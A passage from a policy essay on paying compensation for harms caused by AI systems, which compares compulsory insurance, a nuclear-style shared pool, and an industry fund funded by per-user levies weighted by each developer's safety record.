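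Governments could make AI developers buy insurance, as they do with drivers. Germany's medicines law, passed after thalidomide, requires drug companies to have cover, but its strict-liability rules cap total lump-sum payments for injuries from the same drug at €120 million. In a disaster the size of thalidomide, with about 10,000 affected children, that would average €12,000 per child. A requirement to insure would also do little for someone making a claim in 2045 if the developer closed in 2035 and its cover ended then. The law would have to make developers pay in advance for cover that continues after they close.

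American nuclear operators combine compulsory insurance with a shared pool. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. A similar scheme could suit a sudden AI disaster with an identifiable cause, but it would work less well for a gradual rise in depression, because developers would dispute whose models had contributed, and some might no longer exist to pay.

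An industry fund that collects money in advance would avoid that last problem. The new directive lets countries create funds for people who cannot get compensation from a liable company, preferably without using public revenue. In the earlier example, €1 billion of harm a year would require a levy of €10 per user. If the fund could not tell whom the model had harmed and paid all 1.1 million people in full, the levy would be €110. A flat levy would give a careful developer no advantage over a careless one, so the rate should depend partly on each company's safety record.

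The vaccine fund could add intussusception to its list only after researchers had linked it to RotaShield. An AI fund would need the same kind of evidence for each harm, and would have to start collecting money before anyone knew which harms it would cover.
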